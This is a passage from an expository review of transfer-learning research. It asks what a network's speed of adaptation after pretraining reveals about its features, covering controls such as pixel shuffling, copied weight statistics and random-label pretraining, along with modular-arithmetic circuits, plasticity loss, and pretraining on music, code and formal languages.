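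As the blocks became smaller, the final accuracy of both networks fell. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining also shrank, as feature reuse would predict. On the drawings it did not shrink, so something other than visual features must have been helping there.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured learning speed as the average accuracy on the training images over 100 epochs. The pretrained networks learned at roughly the same speed whatever the block size, while the from-scratch networks became much slower as the blocks shrank. Pretraining therefore increased speed most when the images contained no visual features to recognise.

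They attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics. Shuffling pixels changes their positions but not the distribution of their values, so weights that suit the range of values in ordinary photographs still suit shuffled photographs. The experiment does not identify which property of the weights produces the benefit, because the pretrained network keeps all its weights. It also does not show how much visual features speed up training on intact images. Training accuracy includes images that a network has memorised, so fast progress on shuffled images does not mean the network is learning anything general.

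Fine-tuning from earlier stages of pretraining gave further evidence that speed and final accuracy have partly different causes. The speed benefit began to level off after about 10 epochs of pretraining, but final accuracy on the new tasks, which used photographs and clip art, kept improving until about epoch 60.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found that pretrained networks generally did better with a lower learning rate, and networks trained from scratch with a higher one. Using the same rate for both can distort a comparison between them, as in the dispute over frozen language transformers.

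### Staying in one loss basin

Neyshabur and colleagues next examined where fine-tuning takes the weights. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights in a network. To compare two trained networks with weights Θ and Θ′, they tested a series of blends:

(1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′, with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 0.5, each weight in the blend is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. If all the blends perform about as well as the originals, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If performance drops sharply somewhere between the two networks, a barrier separates them.

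Researchers generally found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some blends of the two networks' weights did slightly better than either original. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them even when both started from the same random weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to keep two networks in one basin. The pretrained copies seemed to share a basin even when the researchers had fine-tuned one on photographs and the other on drawings or clip art.

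On clip art, the distance between the fine-tuned copies' weights (the square root of the sum of squared differences) was also smaller, at 178 compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned copies had more similar activations too, and they made similar mistakes.

These results show that fine-tuning preserves much of what pretraining produced, which is evidence for feature reuse. However, a network may stay in a basin simply because the loss there is easy to reduce. To find out whether the particular arrangement of the pretrained weights matters, researchers have to change the weights.

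### Copying only the weight statistics

Raghu and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of the pretrained weights in each layer, then drew every weight of a new network independently from a normal distribution with that layer's mean and variance. The new network had the same scaling as the pretrained one but none of its features. On retinal images and chest X-rays, it still learned faster than a network with ordinary random weights. The gain appeared for four of the five chest conditions and was weaker in smaller networks.

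They also tried shuffling the pretrained weights, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Training was then about as fast as when they copied only the mean and variance, so the exact distribution of values seems to add little. They suggest that any further speedup might have to come from correlations between weights.

The same statistics also accounted for much of the performance gain when data was scarce. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.933 from ordinary random weights, 0.944 from copied statistics and 0.948 from the full pretrained weights. Copying the statistics provided 0.011 of the 0.015 gain. With 100,000 images, all three networks scored between 0.958 and 0.960.

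Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on five medical datasets in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*. They also tested more architectures, including vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine them. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The datasets use different scoring measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

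| Dataset (images) | DeiT-S: random | DeiT-S: statistics | DeiT-S: full weights | ResNet-50: random | ResNet-50: statistics | ResNet-50: full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (3,662) | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions (about 25,000) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
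| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

On the two largest datasets, pretraining made little difference to ResNet-50's final performance, as Raghu and colleagues had found. On lymph-node tissue, copying the statistics produced nearly all of the small gain, although the differences are close to the variation between runs. On skin lesions, the dataset most similar to ImageNet, copying the statistics did not help, while copying the full weights raised the score from 0.664 to 0.795. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier study had examined an unusual case, because its datasets were large and their images were very unlike ImageNet photographs.

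The vision transformer, DeiT-S, needed the full weights on every dataset. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image and combines nearby pixels, so it has a useful inductive bias before any training. DeiT-S has to learn to attend to nearby patches, and it did not learn this from the medical images when the researchers copied only the statistics. Swin, a transformer with some of the built-in structure of a convolutional network, generally relied on the full weights more than the convolutional networks did and less than DeiT-S.

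The scores in the table describe final performance, but Matsoukas and colleagues also tested speed. They started from networks that had only the statistics of the pretrained weights, then restored the full weights from the input upwards. Training converged faster as they restored more layers. In convolutional networks, the speed rose roughly in line with the number of restored layers, while in vision transformers most of the gain came from the first half. Weight statistics therefore explain only part of the speed in these networks. For convolutional networks, the result differs from that of Raghu and colleagues, who found most of the benefit in the lowest layers.

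### Pretraining on random labels

A network that copies only the statistics of the pretrained weights has none of the correlations between them. If the full weights work better, the reason could be that they contain features for recognising objects, or that their correlations match simpler regularities in the images. Pretraining on random labels helps to distinguish these possibilities. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can perfectly learn completely random labels for their training images. These labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them and learns nothing about real categories.

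In one experiment in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pretrained the convolutional network VGG16 on 20,000 small photographs, each with one of five random labels. Training tends to make weights larger, which can itself speed up later learning, so the researchers scaled each layer back to its original overall size. The rescaled network still learned 25,000 new photographs faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

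They traced much of it to the principal components of the images, which are the directions in which the data vary most, ranked by the amount of variation. In a 3-by-3-pixel patch of a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so patches usually vary more in overall brightness than in fine detail. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 27 numbers, so the patches have 27 principal components.

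If Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the patches, which records how their values vary together, each component *vᵢ* satisfies

Σₓvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ

where σᵢ² is the variance of the patches in that direction. Maennel and colleagues proved that, after training on random labels, the covariance matrix Σ_w of the first-layer weights has the same components:

Σ_w vᵢ = τᵢ²vᵢ, with τᵢ = f(σᵢ)

The function *f* gives the spread of the weights along each component. In the researchers' experiments, it generally rose and then fell as σ increased. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed around zero and that the initial weights have no preferred direction. Random labels don't favour any direction, so directions differ only in how much the inputs vary along them. Real photographs do not meet the assumption about the inputs, but the researchers found close alignment on them too. They also found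 it with real labels, so ordinary pretraining can produce the same effect.

To test whether the alignment caused the faster learning, researchers replaced the trained first-layer filters with new ones drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. In a simple network, the new filters reproduced almost all of the speed gain, so very little of it depended on the particular filters learned in pretraining.

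The researchers then built starting weights for several layers from the principal components of the training images, without pretraining. After 100 steps on real labels, a network with three such layers had 41 per cent accuracy on its training images, compared with 31 per cent for one that started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the figures were 68 and 58 per cent, and accuracy on new images was 56 and 53 per cent. The network with the three constructed layers matched the performance of one whose first three layers came from pretraining on random labels.

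Random-label pretraining can also slow later learning. This happened with VGG16 when Maennel and colleagues used larger initial weights, slightly different training settings and 50 random classes instead of five. Many neurons in the later layers became inactive once the new task began, which left the network with less usable capacity. In a simpler network, adding neurons reduced the harm.

They report that, across a wide range of settings, random-label pretraining very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. The results were less consistent on ImageNet. In one set of experiments with smaller samples, only ResNet-18 benefited. It was also the only architecture whose weights they had not scaled back, so its advantage could have come partly from larger weights.

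### Which explanations the controls rule out

Each control removes one possible source of the speed gain. If the gain survives, it is not evidence for whatever the control removed.

| Control | What it removes | What a surviving gain does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the pixels of the new images | Edges, textures and shapes in the new task | Reuse of visual features |
| Copy only the mean and variance of each layer | The arrangement of the pretrained weights | Reuse of any learned feature |
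| Pretrain on random labels | Information about real categories | Knowledge of the categories |
| Draw new filters with the same covariance | The particular filters learned in pretraining | Reuse of those filters |

If one of these controls learns as fast as the trained network, the network may still contain useful features. But its speed is little evidence of them, because it would be about as likely to learn that fast without them (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

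If a network adapts faster from the full trained weights than from weights that copy only their statistics, the arrangement of the weights matters. To attribute the difference to meaningful features, a researcher must also rule out simpler correlations, such as alignment with principal components. For DeiT-S, Matsoukas and colleagues had evidence beyond higher scores, because they identified a pattern of local attention that the full weights supplied and the statistics did not.

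The size of each effect may differ in language models. Neyshabur and colleagues note that transfer in text differs from transfer in images in several ways, including the nature of the data, the usefulness of untrained representations and the methods of pretraining. A researcher who wants to infer features from how quickly a current language model adapts would need to run these controls on that model.

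## The same algorithm at different speeds

Networks that do modular arithmetic are more useful than image classifiers for testing inferences about algorithms, because they are much better understood. Nobody has a full description of how an image classifier recognises a fox, but researchers can identify the algorithm inside a modular arithmetic network and then check whether its adaptation speed would have led them to the right conclusion.

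### Adding numbers as angles

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers modulo *p* by adding their angles on a circle. On the simplest circle, neighbouring numbers are 360/*p* degrees apart. On other circles each step is two, three or more times as large, so counting through all the numbers goes round several times. The number of turns is the circle's frequency, *k*. The network adds the angles of *a* and *b* on a few such circles and gives every possible answer *c* a score:

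score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k(a + b − c) / p)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5. At frequency 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. They add up to 504, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
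| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 is enough to identify the right answer, but adding frequency 2 increases that answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter more with a larger modulus because the neighbours of the right answer also score highly on a single circle, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Modulo 31, they score 0.98 at frequency 1.

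The network has no angles as such, only their sines and cosines. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives the identity that earlier analyses had found at work in these networks:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For subtraction, the minus sign on the right-hand side becomes a plus. A network trained on addition therefore already has the sines and cosines that subtraction needs, but its hidden neurons combine them for *a* + *b* rather than *a* − *b*.

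### One algorithm in two circuits

Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60 per cent of the 961 possible pairs of numbers modulo 31, and tested them on the rest. The first training procedure used Adam, a standard optimiser, with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. A neuron stays in use only if its gradient, the signal that determines how its weights change, is strong enough to resist this pull. In the second procedure, the researchers rescaled the gradients of all neurons in the first hidden layer to the same size, without changing their directions.

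They estimated how many neurons each network used from *aⱼ*, the overall size of the weights leading out of neuron *j*:

effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² ÷ Σ aⱼ²

If two of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the other two have none, the effective number is 2² ÷ 2 = 2. Using this calculation, Sager and colleagues got about 154 neurons for the first procedure and 254 for the second. The first left about 84 neurons nearly unused, meaning their outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the layer's average size, and the second left none. They call the first circuit concentrated and the second distributed.

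To check that the algorithm was the same, the researchers fitted a formula made of the cosine scores to each network's outputs, using only the training pairs. For both networks, the formula alone gave the right answer for every held-back pair. Further tests ruled out the Pizza algorithm. However, the formula explained only 57 per cent of the variation in the concentrated network's output scores and 42 per cent in the distributed network's. The unexplained variation differed a good deal between runs, so there was little sign of a second shared algorithm. The distributed network also relied on more frequencies. When the researchers kept only the eight strongest, its accuracy fell to 86 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the concentrated network.

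### Unused neurons as spare capacity

Sager and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of both networks on subtraction, using the first procedure regardless of which procedure had produced the network. The concentrated network took 640 epochs and the distributed one took 1,540. Partial rescaling of the gradients gave times in between.

Overall weight size cannot explain the difference, because it was nearly the same in both networks. The gap also remained when the researchers used a learning rate three times as high or a third as high. In another experiment, they made two copies of a trained network and continued training them on addition, each with one of the two procedures. The copy that kept its concentrated circuit later learned subtraction in 608 epochs, while the copy whose circuit had spread out took 1,052. Spreading out an algorithm the network had already learned was therefore enough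 to slow its learning of subtraction.

To test whether the nearly unused neurons mattered, they permanently removed 75 to 96 of these neurons from each concentrated network. Afterwards, accuracy on addition was 99.6 per cent. The table shows the average number of epochs the networks then needed to learn five new tasks, in a separate set of five runs.

| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, nearly unused neurons removed | Distributed | From scratch |
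|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| b − a | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| a + b, with the answers relabelled at random | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

On *a* − *b*, removing the neurons closed about two thirds of the gap between the concentrated and distributed networks. It also eliminated most of the concentrated network's advantage over training from scratch. The likely explanation is that the network can use these neurons to learn subtraction without disturbing the ones that carry out addition.

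Spare neurons do not account for the whole gap. Even the weakest rescaling that Sager and colleagues tried left no neurons nearly unused, and networks trained with it took 940 epochs to learn subtraction. Stronger rescaling spread the circuit further and raised the time to 1,540 epochs. The researchers suggest that learning subtraction then requires changing a larger share of the neurons that addition relies on, but they did not test this separately.

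Neither type of circuit had a consistent advantage on tasks that change only the readout, the last step from hidden neurons to output, so the distributed network was not a poor learner in general. These tasks were adding 7 to every answer and relabelling the answers at random. Pretrained networks learned them 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than networks trained from scratch.

Multiplication modulo 31, which pretraining made slower to learn, can also work by adding angles, but the numbers have to be in a different order around the circle. Every number from 1 to 30 is a power of 3 modulo 31, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so the order would be 1, 3, 9, 27, 19 and so on. A network that has arranged the numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 has them in the wrong order for multiplication. The concentrated network also had its spare neurons available for multiplication, but it learned no faster than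 a fresh network.

### Consequences for the third premise

The network adapted to subtraction much faster only when it had both the right features and spare neurons. Its speed of adaptation is therefore evidence about the two together, and the third premise fails if a researcher attributes the speed-up to the algorithm alone.

Both networks learned *a* + *b* + 7 quickly, so using it as the new task would not have made the distributed network look as if it lacked an algorithm for modular addition. But a network that looked up every sum in a complete table could also learn this task quickly, by relabeling its answers. Fast learning would therefore show that the network computes *a* + *b* modulo 31, but not how. The speed of learning subtraction depends more on the network's method, but it is also sensitive to how many neurons are free.

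These results come from a new preprint on small networks. All the transfer experiments used arithmetic modulo 31, and the checks on the algorithm covered only addition. Spare capacity also depends on the optimiser. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights using Adam and the same kind of weight decay, and found that 24 per cent of the neurons in its feedforward layers were nearly unused. With AdamW, a common variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the figure was 0.9 per cent. They did not measure how quickly either language model adapted, so the effect of spare neurons on adaptation speed outside arithmetic is unclear.

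### How networks lose plasticity

In other research, inactive neurons are a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the neuron's gradient is also zero, so its weights stop changing and it is effectively dead. The nearly unused neurons in the addition networks had weak outgoing weights, but removing them slowed adaptation, so at least some of them could still learn.

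In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse at every learning rate tested.

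In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five image classes, then added five more at a time until it had 100, training it at each stage on all the classes so far. They compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the older network fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. It had seen every class at least as often as the new network had, so a lack of relevant experience cannot explain its lower accuracy.

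To see what had changed inside such networks, the researchers used 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different random order. As performance declined, three things happened:

- More neurons died, up to 25 per cent of them at one learning rate.
- The average size of the weights grew.
- The effective rank fell, which means that more of the neurons carried redundant information.

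*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports a similar pattern in four architectures, in which dead or duplicate neurons became more common as training accuracy fell.

Larger weights can slow learning even if no neurons die. *SingularClip* (2026) explains this for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. In the affected parts of the network, multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to weights of length 1 turns them by about 6 degrees, but if the weights have length 10, the same update turns them by about 0.6 degrees.

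None of these symptoms is a reliable measure of plasticity on its own. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without worsening any of the three symptoms. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that, in one comparison of training methods, weight size distinguished the two architectures but not the methods, while effective rank did put the methods in order.

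Resetting neurons can prevent much of the damage. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets one of the least-used neurons by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. At first the neuron has no effect on the output, but it can learn, so it provides the kind of spare capacity that helped the concentrated addition network. With this method, the network that learned 100 classes in stages showed no loss of plasticity.

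### Long training in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the vocabulary tables. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve, which is smaller when the copy learns faster.

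At first, further training on the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually the trend reversed in every model. The smallest got worse immediately after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. A power law gave a rough fit to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of weights. A model ten times as large can train for about 6.7 times as long before it starts to decline. The law predicts that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but the researchers only tested much smaller models.

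Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed throughout training, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task. Abrupt changes may still make it worse, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of an issue when the data change gradually.

The effects were fairly small, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured them against each model's own performance after the first cycle, so a model that had lost plasticity in this sense might still have learned Vietnamese much faster than an untrained one. The researchers found no single cause of the loss. In a model with 53 million weights, more than 95 per cent of the neurons in one layer became nearly inactive. But a model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity without any increase in inactive neurons after the fifth cycle.

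*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens. The paper attributes the drop to weights becoming more sensitive to any change, so that fine-tuning damages existing abilities more. A heavily trained model can also look less capable after fine-tuning because it learns the new task slowly, which is a different problem.

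Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Two models with similar pretraining data could therefore adapt differently because of a pretraining setting unrelated to the new task.

Slow adaptation to a task is weaker evidence that a network lacks the relevant structure if loss of plasticity has made the network slow to learn everything. To check for this, a researcher can also measure how quickly the network learns a task that does not depend on that structure.

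### Stopping pretraining early

If long training reduces plasticity, the network that is best at its first task may not be the best starting point for a second. Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021) tested this in *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* They trained image networks on small photographs of either living or non-living things for 200 epochs, saved a copy every 10 epochs, and fine-tuned the copies on the other group with as few as 10 images per class. In both architectures they tested, some copies saved before performance on the first task peaked did better on the second task than the copy saved at the peak. The difference was smaller with 50 or 250 images per class.

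One explanation is that the later copies had become too specialised in the first group. To test this, Gutstein and colleagues replaced the output layer of the best network with random weights and retrained it on the *same* task, with 10 images per class. Specialised features should have helped, but the network ended up less accurate than one with no pretraining. Missing features cannot easily explain this, because the network had recently performed the task at its best level and only its output layer was new.

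The amount of training mattered more than the variety of images. When Gutstein and colleagues cut one of their datasets to 50 images per class, long pretraining no longer did any harm. When they showed the network each of those images ten times per epoch, the harm returned. The decline in transfer also coincided with scheduled cuts in the learning rate during pretraining, and when they postponed the cuts, the decline came later too. They took their training settings from earlier work on training from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues found that pretrained networks often do better with a lower learning rate, so more careful fine-tuning might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

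## Transfer from music, code and formal languages

A network pretrained on English may learn Spanish quickly partly because the two languages share words and subject matter. To rule that out, researchers pretrain networks on data that shares neither with Spanish, such as piano music or strings of brackets. If a network still learns Spanish better than a suitable control, it must have gained something more abstract from pretraining, though this could be just well-scaled weights.

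### Spanish after music, code or brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) applied this design to LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time and carry forward information about earlier words. They trained them on many kinds of data, froze the recurrent weights, and trained new word embeddings on Spanish. The embeddings could capture the properties of each word, but the way of combining words had to come from the frozen weights. The researchers also gave every language its own set of word labels, so a word spelled the same way in English and Spanish counted as two unrelated words.

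They measured perplexity on new Spanish text. A perplexity of 100 means that the network's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Matching pairs, nested | 171 |
| Matching pairs, not nested | 170 |
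| Java code without comments | 139 |
| Korean | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Italian | 67 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Word frequencies alone helped very little, as the two random corpora show. Although music has a vocabulary of only 310 symbols, it prepared the network far better than random words with Spanish frequencies. The amount of data cannot explain this, because the random corpora had 100 million tokens, the music 23 million and the code 9.5 million. Among 12 human languages, those with grammar closer to Spanish generally gave lower perplexities.

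Music differs from random words in many ways, so its success doesn't show which structure transferred. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) lists parallels between music and language, such as that between a returning theme and subject-verb agreement, but any of them could be irrelevant. To narrow down the possibilities, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky built two artificial corpora from pairs of matching numbers. In one, the pairs nest like brackets in an equation, so the most recently opened pair always closes first, while in the other, pairs can cross.

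The two corpora worked equally well, so nesting is not necessary for this kind of transfer. The ability to look back for a number that still lacks its partner seems to be just as useful. But the corpora also differed in the distance between partners. In the crossing corpus, this distance followed the distances between grammatically linked words in real Spanish sentences, while in the nested corpus it depended on random choices to open or close a pair. A benefit from nesting in one corpus could have offset a benefit from Spanish-like distances in the other.

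The random corpora are also a harsh baseline, because an LSTM trained on them could be a worse starting point than an untrained one. Each word is independent of the others, so the network gains nothing by remembering earlier words and may learn to ignore them. The study did not include an untrained LSTM for comparison.

### Formal languages before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, included networks without any earlier training. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights, all of them trainable, first on a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and then on about 665 million tokens of English web text. Researchers call the short first phase pre-pretraining. The table gives the loss on English after the best duration of pre-pretraining for each formal language. The controls had 500 steps of pre-pretraining, and each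 figure is uncertain by about 0.015.

| Pre-pretraining data | Example | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 |
| More English | | 3.754 |
| One type of bracket, nested | ((())) | 3.760 |
| Several types, nested | ([{}]) | 3.743 |
| Several types, free to cross | ([{])} | 3.741 |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | 3.792 |
| Random numbers | | 3.798 |
| Random zeros and ones | | 3.810 |

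Random strings made the model slightly worse than no pre-pretraining, so it is not true that any first phase helps.

Hu and colleagues had predicted that a helpful language would have hierarchical dependencies and be definable in C-RASP, a restricted programming language. Transformers can carry out every C-RASP program, and they seem to learn languages defined in C-RASP in a way that extends to longer strings. The researchers classify Shuffle Dyck, the language of crossing brackets, as meeting both conditions, while the copying language meets neither.

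The other results fit the prediction less well. The language with a single type of bracket meets both conditions but helped less than the one with several nested types, which C-RASP cannot define. It has only two symbols, compared with 128 in the others, so vocabulary size may have mattered more. Nested and crossing brackets reached almost the same loss, but crossing brackets needed only 500 steps of pre-pretraining, while nested ones worked best with about 1,000.

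The control with more English lowered the loss by 0.026, two thirds of the 0.039 reduction from crossing brackets. This control had 500 extra steps of text and a second warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require a formal language, and the part specific to brackets is small.

Training on brackets had a clearer advantage on a test of verbatim retrieval, in which a passage repeats a list of words and the model should predict the second copy. The loss was 3.393 without pre-pretraining, 3.354 after more English and 3.297 after crossing brackets. On a test of grammatical judgement, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 71.8 per cent, a gain within the variation between runs.

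Hu and colleagues measured how many training tokens pre-pretraining saves in a model with a billion weights. Without pre-pretraining, the model reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens of English. When it was first trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, which is 33 per cent fewer.

### Locating the transferred structure

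Hu and colleagues tested whether the network still uses anything it learned from brackets, since a lower loss doesn't show this. They searched the bracket-trained model for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and disabled the other half of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average.

The model did significantly better with only the heads chosen for brackets than with the same number chosen at random. It did poorly with only the heads that had mattered less for brackets. The heads formed in the first phase therefore remained important. This is direct evidence that the model reused components, but it doesn't establish that the heads do the same thing with sentences as with brackets. The model also did better with all its heads than with the selected half, so other heads contributed too.

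Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, instead located structure by transferring parts of a network. They pretrained tiny transformers on data generated by simple rules, copied either all the weights or only one kind of layer into a new network, and trained the whole network on a second task. In one task, the network read 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of a given symbol. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs with the same amount of training. Networks with random starting weights reached 11.3 per cent.

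| First task | All weights (%) | Attention only (%) | Feedforward only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Tracking a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |

A stack is a list from which the network can remove only the newest item.

After pretraining on copying, the complete network learned to recall symbols hardly better than an untrained one. But its attention layers alone raised accuracy to 99 per cent, so the network did contain structure useful for recall, and some other part of it had prevented that structure from being used. This is a strong counterexample to the inference that a network which adapts slowly to a task has learned nothing useful for it.

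The results on nested brackets also show the method's limits. Transferring the complete network worked, but transferring either kind of layer alone was not enough. The two kinds may have to work together, or the benefit may depend on the embeddings, which the partial transfers replaced with random values. The complete stack-trained network averaged 55%, but with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between runs, so the average describes few individual networks well.

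Shinnick and colleagues then shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, as Raghu and colleagues had done with image networks. Accuracy on recall fell from 98.9 to 17.2 per cent, so almost all the benefit depended on how the weights were arranged. Accuracy at predicting the last word in passages from simple stories fell only from 41.6 to 41.1 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for random starting weights. Sorting also kept most of its gain. Because most of the small gain on language survived shuffling, it is poor evidence that the network had transferred an algorithm.

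Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that, in larger language models, transferring the attention layers helped more with Java code, while transferring the feedforward layers helped more with natural language. With only 2.1 million tokens of rule-generated data and all weights transferred, a model needed 55 per cent of the usual web text to match the baseline loss. Transferring only the feedforward layers reduced this to 42 per cent. Jiang and colleagues leave open how data containing no facts about the world improved the feedforward layers, which researchers often think of as a store of facts.

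### The nonsense-pretraining objection

*Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021) reports that models pretrained on randomly chosen nonsense words performed nearly as well as ordinary pretrained models on several summarisation benchmarks. It suggests that much of the benefit may come from starting weights that are easier to train. Shinnick and colleagues also point to *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022), in which learning to repeat the input was useful pretraining. If nonsense or copying is enough to improve later learning, a gain from pretraining on brackets is weak evidence that a network has learned anything like grammar.

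A difference in training tasks can explain the apparent conflict between these results and the failure of random words and strings in the earlier experiments. A network that predicts the next word in a random sequence has no relationship between words to learn. The summarisation models had to turn an input text into an output text, which can require operations such as finding and copying words, even if the words mean nothing. Pretraining on nonsense can therefore teach a network operations on sequences without teaching it about real words and sentences.

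The format may also explain why copying helped in one setting and harmed in another. Shinnick and colleagues marked where the copy began and trained the network only on the copied part. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on the whole string, including the first half, which is unpredictable in their copying language.

To test whether better starting weights fully explain the benefit, researchers need source data that looks similar but follows different rules. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, which kept their frequencies but broke the rule that had generated them, and the benefit on algorithmic tasks disappeared. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of crossing brackets that matched only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples. All the imitations helped less than real brackets, though those that matched triples came closest. Local statistics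 therefore account for part of the benefit, and the full rule adds to it.

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) made an even closer comparison. They pretrained models to give the final contents of a list after a sequence of operations that each add an item (push) or remove one (pop). In one version the list was a stack, which removes the newest item, and in the other it was a queue, which removes the oldest. The input sequences were identical. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the stack contains A and C, while the queue contains B and C.

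Both kinds of model had similar losses after ordinary pretraining on text. The researchers then fine-tuned them to answer questions that require several facts. Stack training raised the score on one benchmark by 3.9 points out of 100 in a model with 135 million weights, but queue training gave worse results than random starting weights. A general improvement in starting weights would not easily explain this difference. On a synthetic version of the task, networks given only the mean and variance of the stack-trained weights gained much less than networks given the full weights.

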